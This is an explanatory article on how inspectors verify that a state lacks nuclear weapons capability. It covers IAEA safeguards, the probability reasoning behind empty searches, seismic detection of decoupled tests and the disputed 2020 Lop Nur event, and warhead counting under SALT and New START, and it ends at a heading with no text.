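# Verifying that an actor lacks a dangerous capability: nuclear, chemical, biological and AI cases

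## What it takes to show that something is absent

In arms control, verification means checking whether a state keeps its commitments. Many of these commitments are promises not to have something. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, all but five member states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Other treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and researchers have begun to ask whether outsiders could check developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way.

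A claim to lack something is hard to verify. A government can show that it owns 500 tanks by lining them up to be counted, but it has nothing similar to show when it claims to have no secret plant for making bomb-grade uranium. If an inspector finds no plant, there may be none, or the inspector may have looked in the wrong place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) concedes that it cannot give "absolute assurance" and offers "credible assurances" instead. Most of the difficulty is in determining what makes an assurance credible, and to whom.

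### Four claims that sound alike

"The country has no weapons programme" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

A claim of absence can be about the past, namely that a country has not done the forbidden work. Records and physical traces provide evidence for or against such a claim. In June 2025 the IAEA (2025) concluded that three places in Iran, which its inspectors had linked to unexplained uranium particles, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Because that finding concerns conduct some two decades earlier, it does not by itself establish what Iran held in 2025.

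Inspectors are best at verifying claims about present holdings, because a stock of material sits somewhere and they can weigh it. But a state with no weapon may still be able to make one quickly, so there is also a claim to verify about how long that would take. The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Both estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made the non-nuclear parts. A state that had done so and held plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal could pass an honest inventory check and still be a week or two from having the metal parts of a bomb.

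No instrument measures intention. IAEA analysts use acquisition path analysis to map the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. The agency's definition of the method excludes any judgement about whether the state intends to follow one.

Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows that a state can have no weapons of mass destruction and still intend to make them, and perhaps be able to do so soon. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but had kept the expertise and planned to start again once sanctions ended.

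### Declared and undeclared

Most inspection systems begin with a declaration, in which the inspected party reports what it has and where. Anything it should have reported but did not is called undeclared. Inspectors then check whether the declared items are as described (correctness) and whether the declaration covers everything it should (completeness).

To check that a state's declaration is correct, inspectors visit the listed sites and count the material there. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder to bound, because inspectors have no list to work from and the whole country to search. A single route to a bomb can involve both problems. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, a state takes declared spent reactor fuel, separates the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and turns the plutonium into metal at a site unknown to the agency. Careful counting could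 expose the missing fuel, but finding the last site takes another kind of information.

For its first decades the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites. That changed after undeclared material and activities were found, around the start of the 1990s, in some states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check also whether states had declared everything. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Where a state has one in force, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

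In 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement, gives the 2025 figures as 75 and 63. The agency draws the broader conclusion when it has evaluated all the information it has and found no indication of diversion or undeclared work, so the strength of that conclusion depends on how much one can infer from finding nothing.

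### What an empty search proves

How much an empty search shows depends mainly on its detection probability, the chance that it finds a violation if there is one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden weapons programme. Among 100 such rivals, 20 would have a programme. Inspectors whose search has a detection probability of 80% would find 16 of these programmes and miss four. They would also find nothing in the 80 countries without a programme. Four of the 84 countries where they found nothing would therefore have one, so an empty search should lower the government's suspicion from 20% to a little under 5%.

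With a detection probability of 30%, the inspectors miss 14 programmes, and 14 out of 94 empty searches is about 15%, so the government has learned little. If instead the 80% search comes up empty and a second, independent team that is just as good then searches, it should miss on average 0.8 of the four remaining programmes. That leaves 0.8 out of 80.8, or about 1%.

The general rule is simplest in odds. Writing *d* for the detection probability:

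odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − *d*)

Odds of 1 to 4 fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%, when an 80% search finds nothing. They never reach zero unless *d* is exactly 1, which is why the IAEA refuses to promise certainty. Inspectors may also fail to settle a dispute, because two governments can reason correctly from the same clean report and still disagree. A more suspicious government that starts at 60% would still see about a 23% chance of a hidden programme after the same search.

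All this assumes that the search never produces a false alarm, a signal of violation where there is none. If it does so in one innocent country out of ten, the inspectors raise 16 true alarms and eight false ones, so a third of their accusations are wrong. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

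This calculation can fail in two ways. First, an adversary may know where the search is weak. An 80% detection probability may be an average. For example, inspectors might catch forbidden work 95% of the time at a declared site and 20% of the time at an undeclared one, and expect cheats to use declared sites in four cases out of five. That averages to 80%, but a cheat who can guess these figures will always choose the undeclared site, where the detection probability is only 20%. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of cheating from 20% to about 17%, while the inspectors believe it has fallen to 5%. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes ways to exploit such weaknesses: a state can borrow material from another plant during an inspection, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, falsify operating records, or obstruct the inspectors.

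The other is that searches can fail together. The drop from 5% to 1% assumes that the second team's failures are independent of the first team's. If both work from the same list of suspect sites or trust the same informant, whatever fooled one is likely to fool the other. If the second team has only a 30% chance of catching what the first missed, the figure falls to about 3.4%. If it has no chance, the figure stays near 5% however many teams search.

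Both problems raise the question of where the 80% detection probability came from. For declared items, inspectors can calculate such a figure because they know how many fuel assemblies there are and can choose how many to test. The IAEA sets target detection probabilities when it plans this work. For undeclared activity, the probability is a judgement, because nobody can draw a random sample of secret factories. Governments that already disagree about the suspect are likely to disagree about that judgement too.

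### A scale of access

What inspectors can detect depends on how close they can get, but closer access exposes more of what the host wants to keep private. Intrusiveness is the usual term for how far a check reaches into these places, records or secrets.

The least intrusive methods need no permission from the other country. States can use their own satellites, sensors and signals collection, known as national technical means, without sending anyone there. These methods work well for things that are large and slow to build. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited one another's battleships without inspections, and British officials were confident that they would hear of a new one from spies or the press. But satellite cameras cannot see inside a building, and the activity inside may be what needs to be verified.

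Reports from the inspected party come next. These are only claims, but a party that files a false report has to keep many other documents consistent with it. Some of those documents are held abroad, and inspectors can compare one state's recorded exports with another's imports. On routine visits to declared sites, inspectors can also measure the material themselves. When they leave, they seal containers and install cameras, which together with later visits give them an unbroken record of where the material is, known as continuity of knowledge. If the record is broken, they have to measure the material again, which is possible only if it is still there.

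Routine visits mostly test whether a host's declaration is correct. To test whether it is also complete, inspectors need to reach places that the host did not offer as part of the routine. The additional protocol allows this within limits. Hosts that agree to such visits often ask for managed access, which lets them shroud or withhold unrelated secrets under agreed rules.

The most intrusive form of verification is inspection anywhere, at any time, with little or no notice. The United States proposed this in the early 1980s, in talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then decided that their own proposal was unacceptable, because it would have exposed American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spying. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant,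 where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The treaty the two sides concluded in 1987 did not include "anytime anywhere" inspections.

### Enough to reassure, too little to endanger

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on this difficulty. In their model one state might arm in secret, and a second state might monitor it and could respond by arming or attacking. Arming and fighting both waste resources, so a deal that avoids them creates a surplus, *S*. The monitoring state can use that surplus to reward restraint, and can withdraw the reward if it catches the other cheating. In any period the first state can cheat by spending *k* on a secret effort, which succeeds with probability λ. Success soon becomes obvious to everyone. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability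 τ. The first state will keep its word as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *G* is how much better the state fares once armed than under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. A higher τ makes the left side larger, so cheating stops being worthwhile at some minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites alone can meet it, the states can make a "closed" deal with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" one.

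A deal must protect the inspected state's security as well. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Beyond a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. The inspected state foresees this and will not open that far. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to verify compliance does not exceed the maximum the inspected state will accept.

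In the model, if inspections reveal nothing except whether a state is cheating, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. On this account, states fail to agree because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating reveal too much else. A possible objection is that the model assumes unlimited access would make detection certain, which is more than the IAEA claims for any inspection. For most weapons this hardly matters, since a deal requires less than certainty. It would matter for something so small or so easily copied that even unlimited access could not make detection likely enough for a deal, because the obstacle would then be detection itself rather than what inspections reveal.

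The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement bans. To verify a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at the core of a bomb, inspectors need to visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. If a treaty instead allowed production but banned making the material into weapons, inspectors might have to visit a great many military bases to rule out weapons work, because it is small-scale and quick and can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

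Some of Coe and Vaynman's best historical evidence comes from the years between the world wars. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could quickly fill out an army. Britain resisted inspection because it had too little to show. Its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that Britain was safe only while other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s similarly, as the result of fear for the regime's survival. The documents are good evidence that officials worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that the talks would otherwise have succeeded. Coe and Vaynman also say that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of those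 races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

In principle, a neutral inspectorate could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state has complied. But both sides have to believe that it will report any violation it finds and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

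### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and two properties of a technology strongly influence the floor and the ceiling. The first, which political scientists call distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's size and shape, how it is made, where it is kept, and how quickly it could be converted. Where distinguishability is poor, inspectors need a closer look to identify what they are seeing, which raises the floor. The second property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration lowers the ceiling because an inspector who comes to see one machine will pass many others on the way.

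Around 1960, Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, and American analysts struggled to tell them apart. By about 1970, satellite photographs could largely distinguish them, because the missiles had moved into silos while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on well-known pads. Warships are also easy to recognise, but shipyards and navies hold many other secrets, which is one reason to monitor limits on warships from outside. Nuclear plants require inspectors inside, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But these plants are separate from most of what an army or an economy does, so a state that admits inspectors to one reveals fairly little about the rest. This helps explain why so many states have accepted safeguards.

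Verification is hardest when a technology looks the same in military and civilian hands and is widely used. Spacecraft met both conditions in the 1970s, when satellites spread through armed forces and commerce, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Biotechnology is in much the same position. States did ban biological weapons, but without inspectors. AI is probably in this position too, since military and civilian systems can run on the same kinds of chips and software.

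These two properties don't settle what states will sign, which also depends on the balance of power and the wish for an advantage. Where both properties are unfavourable, governments may do better to ban certain uses of a technology and watch for those, which requires much less access. But they will usually learn of a violation only after it has harmed someone.

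## Nuclear tests and missiles: monitoring from outside a country

Instruments thousands of kilometres away can pick up the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion, and the silo that holds a long-range missile is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build. Governments that wanted to limit tests and missiles could therefore hope to monitor one another from a distance, with little or no access to each other's territory. This has worked well for large explosions and missile launchers. Small explosions and the warheads inside a missile's nose are much harder to monitor.

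### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They proposed about 180 control posts around the world, which they thought would have a good chance of identifying explosions of five kilotons or more. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Monitors could detect tests in the open air by their fallout, but they would have to tell underground explosions from earthquakes by the way the ground moved.

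An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismometer around it should first register a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which sends out a push in some directions and a pull in others. A single clear pull therefore rules out an explosion. But the first movement is often faint, and for a small event it disappears into the background noise of wind, surf and traffic. Seismologists can also compare two kinds of wave. Explosions mainly produce compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path, while a slipping fault produces strong shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. This comparison also needs good recordings, preferably from several directions. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so anyone trying to detect smaller tests has to sort through far more of them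 with much poorer data.

American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 produced weaker signals than the Geneva experts had assumed, so a test of a given size could be mistaken for a smaller earthquake, of a kind that happens more often. The proposed remedy was to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. By early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three such visits a year and the United States was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each government had chosen its number through a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not through seismology, and both knew that inspectors could spy. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

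An invented example shows roughly how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that seismologists cannot explain 100 Soviet events in a year, that ten of these are secret tests, and that inspectors always recognise a test site when they reach one. If inspectors pick events at random, three inspections have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 53% chance. If better seismometers cut the unexplained events to 40, with the same ten tests among them, three inspections have a 59% chance, so good instruments can more than make up for the four missing inspections. But if a state tests only once, and the test is hidden among 100 events, three inspections have only a 3% chance of catching it and seven have a 7% chance. Governments would still have to judge which of these chances is good enough.

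The talks on a complete ban failed. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could verify compliance without inspectors. It did not cover underground tests. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to keep those below 150 kilotons, but accusations of cheating delayed that treaty's entry into force until 1990. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, each country carried out around 300 more tests in the meantime.

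### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, was the first to forbid every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States and China. The organisation that the treaty would create, the CTBTO, nonetheless operates provisionally from Vienna and has built most of its monitoring network. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026).

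The network uses four kinds of sensor. Seismometers detect underground explosions. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels extremely far in deep water. Infrasound stations measure pressure waves too low for the human ear, such as those from a blast in the atmosphere. None of these instruments can show that an explosion was nuclear, so the network also has radionuclide stations, which draw in air and check it for radioactive particles and, at some stations, for radioactive xenon. Xenon is especially useful after an underground test because it reacts with almost nothing and can seep out through cracks when other products stay trapped. But the wind has to carry it to a station, which can take weeks, and reactors and medical isotope plants also release some.

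Detecting a weak tremor mainly requires separating it from noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), by the seismologist Ivan Kitov, describes the process. Software compares the average signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and flags a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Combining their records improves sensitivity, in theory by the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 should be four times as sensitive as a single seismometer. The software then searches for a place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts review the result. This method is of little use for an event that only one station has recorded.

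The CTBTO estimates that the network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT (half a kiloton) or more, a tenth of the limit that experts hoped for in 1958. The limit varies from place to place. Near an old test site, seismologists can use recordings of past explosions as templates and search for the same pattern in much weaker signals. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate from two experts at an American weapons laboratory that this method might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less.

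The network's most important trials so far have been the six underground tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Its seismic stations detected all of them, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when much of the network was still unbuilt. The radioactive evidence was less consistent. A station in northern Canada found traces of xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, the network found none after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station detected some only 55 days after the 2013 test. The network is therefore very likely to detect ordinary underground tests of about a kiloton or more. These results are weaker evidence about tests that a state tries to hide, because North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to believe it.

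A state that wanted to hide a test might use a method called decoupling. A bomb in a tightly packed hole crushes the rock around it and drives a strong wave into the ground. If the same bomb goes off in the middle of a large cavity, the pressure may be too low to break the walls, so they spring back and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report cited by Liang, the largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and a factor of 20 to 40 is more likely in rock. In theory, then, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons in rock could look like one of 500 tonnes.

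Kitov estimates that decoupling a one-kiloton test requires a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, which means digging out some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a ten-kiloton test would need about 335,000 cubic metres, and the tester would have to hide the spoil from satellites. A tunnel is simpler to dig than a sphere but reduces the signal only by a factor of about five to ten. Radioactive gas may escape through cracks whatever the shape. The tester also cannot be sure in advance how well decoupling will work, which the academy's report describes as a difficult technical problem. Decoupling is therefore a more plausible way to hide a test of a few hundred tonnes than one of ten kilotons.

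### The events of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. Chinese officials called the charge groundless and said that the United States wanted an excuse to resume testing, which President Trump had ordered in October 2025.

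The CTBTO responded to each speech. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, stated that the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February he stated that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below its 500-tonne limit, and that "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from a Japanese research institute, finds the change unexplained. The statements are compatible, since an event can be too small to show the characteristics of a test, but many readers of the first would have thought that the instruments had recorded nothing. The CTBTO could accurately report that the network had not detected a test of 500 tonnes or more. The network is so unlikely to detect a test that shook the ground only as much as a ten-tonne explosion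 that failing to identify one is barely evidence that none took place.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, estimated from its own analysis that the events were 3 to 15 tonnes in size. It found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could not fix the location precisely. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the shaking, and that nothing in the published signal was unique to a nuclear test or even to an explosion.

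SWP's paper is much closer to the American view. It argues that the signal fits neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast, and that the 12-second gap fits an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. The positions that the CTBTO published are hard to reconcile with this theory. They lie nearly 60 kilometres apart, but an explosion and the collapse of its cavity happen in the same place. Osugi also places both positions more than 100 kilometres from the test site. With so little data, the positions could be badly wrong. The theory could then still hold, but the positions would be poor evidence that anything happened at Lop Nur.

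The argument from yield has a similar weakness. SWP multiplies an American estimate of ten tonnes by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling in rock. The resulting 200 to 400 tonnes would be too powerful for the chemical experiments that the treaty permits, which SWP takes as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear. But the main reason to assume decoupling is the suspicion that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, a ten-tonne chemical explosion would explain the estimate. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

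Other evidence gathered from outside China has not settled whether the alleged 2020 test took place. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving a mark on the surface. They also suggest that Lop Nur's salt lake suits decoupling, but Liang notes that China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock. Analysts also use commercial satellite images to monitor Iranian nuclear sites and AI data centres.

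Kitov searched the network's recordings again with the template method and found 30 events in the wider region over three days, where the official bulletin listed one. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. He did not know the exact time of the alleged test when he ran the search, so he could not match any of the events to it. The search still shows how much activity the bulletin misses in this part of Asia, where he estimates it is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

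Larger events near Lop Nur are easier to classify. After a magnitude 4.8 event there in February 2022, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) could compare recordings from across central Asia. They found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* that the event resembled the region's past earthquakes more than China's past tests. The 2020 signal was about a hundred times weaker on the magnitude scale.

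Better evidence may already exist. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from their own dense network, and China could point outsiders to them. The United States might hold intercepted conversations or air samples from its collection aircraft, but it has published no such evidence about this event. If the treaty were in force, a member could also ask for an on-site inspection. A team would look for radioactive traces and use gravity and seismic surveys to find hidden cavities. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so one inspection could not cover both of the positions that the CTBTO published.

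On 30 September 2026, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear explosion. Such experiments could help detect future tests, but they cannot provide a second good recording of the June 2020 event.

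### How much doubt is acceptable

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued, in a history of nuclear verification that Daley summarises, that no measurement can establish whether verification is "adequate". Governments have to decide whether they can tolerate what inspectors' instruments are likely to miss. Daley gives the example of decoupling, a real effect whose importance depended on assumptions about geology, digging and leaks. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state and treat any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters could stress how hard decoupling was and what a state would suffer if caught. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty by 51 votes to 48, and SWP lists the difficulty of checking China and Russia among the reasons.

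The history of the argument gives Gallagher some support. In 1958 the experts hoped to identify tests of five kilotons. The network now does ten times better, and the current dispute is over a signal equivalent to about ten tonnes, 500 times smaller than the 1958 figure. If doubts about a ban had been purely technical, this improvement should have reduced them more than it has. Doubts may also have persisted because small tests matter more now that weapons designers can combine a little new data with powerful computer models. Both explanations may be true, and the seismic record cannot distinguish between them.

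Daley replies that the technical evidence still limits what anyone can reasonably claim. Detection limits and false alarm rates can be measured, and evasion has drawbacks. One weak recording can't prove whether China tested, whatever politicians decide, and a senator who insists that an ordinary five-kiloton test could easily go unnoticed is wrong. Cases in between require judgement, which should depend on what a cheat could gain. The academy's report concluded that undetected tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help to improve warhead designs. A government can therefore be fairly content with the present network if it worries mainly about large new weapons, but not if it worries about small battlefield weapons.

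The 1996 treaty is harder to monitor because its limit is zero. Laboratories may legally compress plutonium with explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction begins, and a test just over that line might release far too little energy for a distant seismometer to detect. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. This would bring the limit closer to what instruments can detect, but it would allow some of the tests the treaty was meant to stop.

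### Counting silos, then warheads

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles, they chose to limit things that each could already see. *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on why arms control has declined, traces the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to a secret letter of January 1967, in which President Johnson told the Soviet premier that an arms race would bring both sides "colossal costs" without making either much safer. The agreements of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and restricted defences against them. They provided for no inspectors, so each side would check compliance with its own satellites and other national technical means. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them.

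This rule was well suited to monitoring by satellite. A silo stays in place, and satellites passing over for months will photograph its excavation. Missile submarines are visible while they are being fitted out in the shipyard, and analysts can count their hatches. Heavy bombers need long runways and usually stand in the open. Satellites could also detect violations if they were large. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not permit one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

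Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. By the 1970s one missile could carry several, each with its own target, so 100 identical silos might hold 100 warheads or 1,000. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, therefore counted missiles by type. If either side had ever flown a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it actually carried. This made the count less accurate, but both sides could check it without inspectors because they could observe flight tests from outside the country, by radar and by intercepting the missile's radio signals.

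That compromise became less attractive when governments wanted deep cuts. A state that had removed some of the warheads from a missile wanted credit for it, and the other side wanted to know that they were gone. Missiles on trucks were another problem, because they could be under cover when a satellite passed over. START, the strategic arms reduction treaty signed in 1991, therefore added detailed data exchanges and several kinds of on-site inspection. Its successor New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and view its front end with the warheads covered, which let them count the objects without learning how the warheads were designed.

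Bombers remained an exception. Although some heavy bombers could carry more than a dozen warheads, New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead because bombers do not carry nuclear weapons on ordinary duty. Shorter-range aircraft never came under such limits, which Perkovich attributes partly to the difficulty of telling whether a plane has nuclear or conventional bombs. Here, as in SALT, the limits of verification shaped what the treaties counted.

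New START expired on 5 February 2026, the day before DiNanno's speech in Geneva. Much of its verification had already stopped. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including data exchanges, in February 2023. The expiry removed the legal limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and the framework under which inspections might have resumed. It also ended each side's commitment not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal forces from them, which even monitoring from outside had relied on.

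The United States and Russia can still count each other's missile silos by satellite. But American Minuteman missiles now carry one warhead each, and some could carry three. If crews added the extra warheads under cover, the silos would look the same in satellite photographs.

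## Material accounting: checking declared plutonium and uranium

Operators of civil nuclear plants declare what nuclear material they hold, and inspectors can enter the plants to check. Using a method called material accountancy, inspectors measure what enters the plant, what leaves and what remains, then compare the results with the operator's books. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls this the "fundamental safeguards measure", with seals and cameras in a supporting role.

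Much of material accounting comes from commercial practice. In 1969, the IAEA inspected a reprocessing plant for the first time, at West Valley, New York. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. According to Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, the plant's customers already had agents there to watch the measurements, because payment depended on how much material the plant recovered. The IAEA's inspectors did much the same, and mostly copied down readings from the operator's own instruments.

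### From the drawings to the seals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The operator of each plant first describes its layout, equipment and flow of material, and inspectors compare the description with the building. They also work out how someone could remove material unnoticed, and choose their checks accordingly.

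The IAEA and the state divide the plant into material balance areas, zones small enough for the operator to measure whatever crosses the boundary. The state reports its opening stock and every later change. Usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and lists everything it finds.

Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's operating records, count items and measure some of them independently. A detector held against a container can pick up the gamma rays or neutrons that uranium and plutonium give off. Chemical analysis of a small sample in a laboratory is more accurate but takes longer. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint glow that inspectors can see through a modified night-vision device. Between visits, seals and cameras help inspectors detect whether anyone has moved or tampered with the material. *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011) reports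 that inspectors carried out 2,036 inspections at 597 sites in 2008.

### How much, and how soon

Nobody can account for every gram, so the IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also sets timeliness goals for how quickly it should detect a sudden diversion.

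| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

An advisory group proposed numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the quantities are about eight times too large. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), he gives his group's estimate that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium. The group estimates that a state with little expertise would need 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb, which is much closer to the IAEA's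 8 kg. The official figure is therefore more defensible for a crude first weapon than for a small or sophisticated one.

The timeliness goals are harder to defend. They allow a month to detect a diversion, but the IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state would need only seven to ten days to turn metal into bomb components. Even a warning that met the goal would leave diplomats little time to act. Cochran finds the IAEA's estimate realistic, because American workers made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

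### Checking items

Accountancy is easiest where the material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans. Inspectors count them all and test a random sample. Suppose that a store holds *N* cans and that a cheat has emptied *d* of them. If inspectors test *n* cans, each emptied can escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, gives

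*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing a diversion from 1,000 cans that each contain 0.8 kg of plutonium, they must test about 259 cans, because a cheat would have to empty ten to collect a significant quantity (8 kg). If each can contains 8 kg, a cheat needs to empty only one, and inspectors must test 950. Inspectors therefore need to seal large items or check nearly all of them, but can test a modest sample of small ones.

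The cheat could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans. A sample of 30 would then very probably include at least one of these cans, but inspectors would need an instrument accurate enough to detect a 10% shortfall. A simple detector that only confirms plutonium is present would miss the theft. Inspectors therefore need quick tests on many items and precise measurements on a few.

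### Why the books never balance

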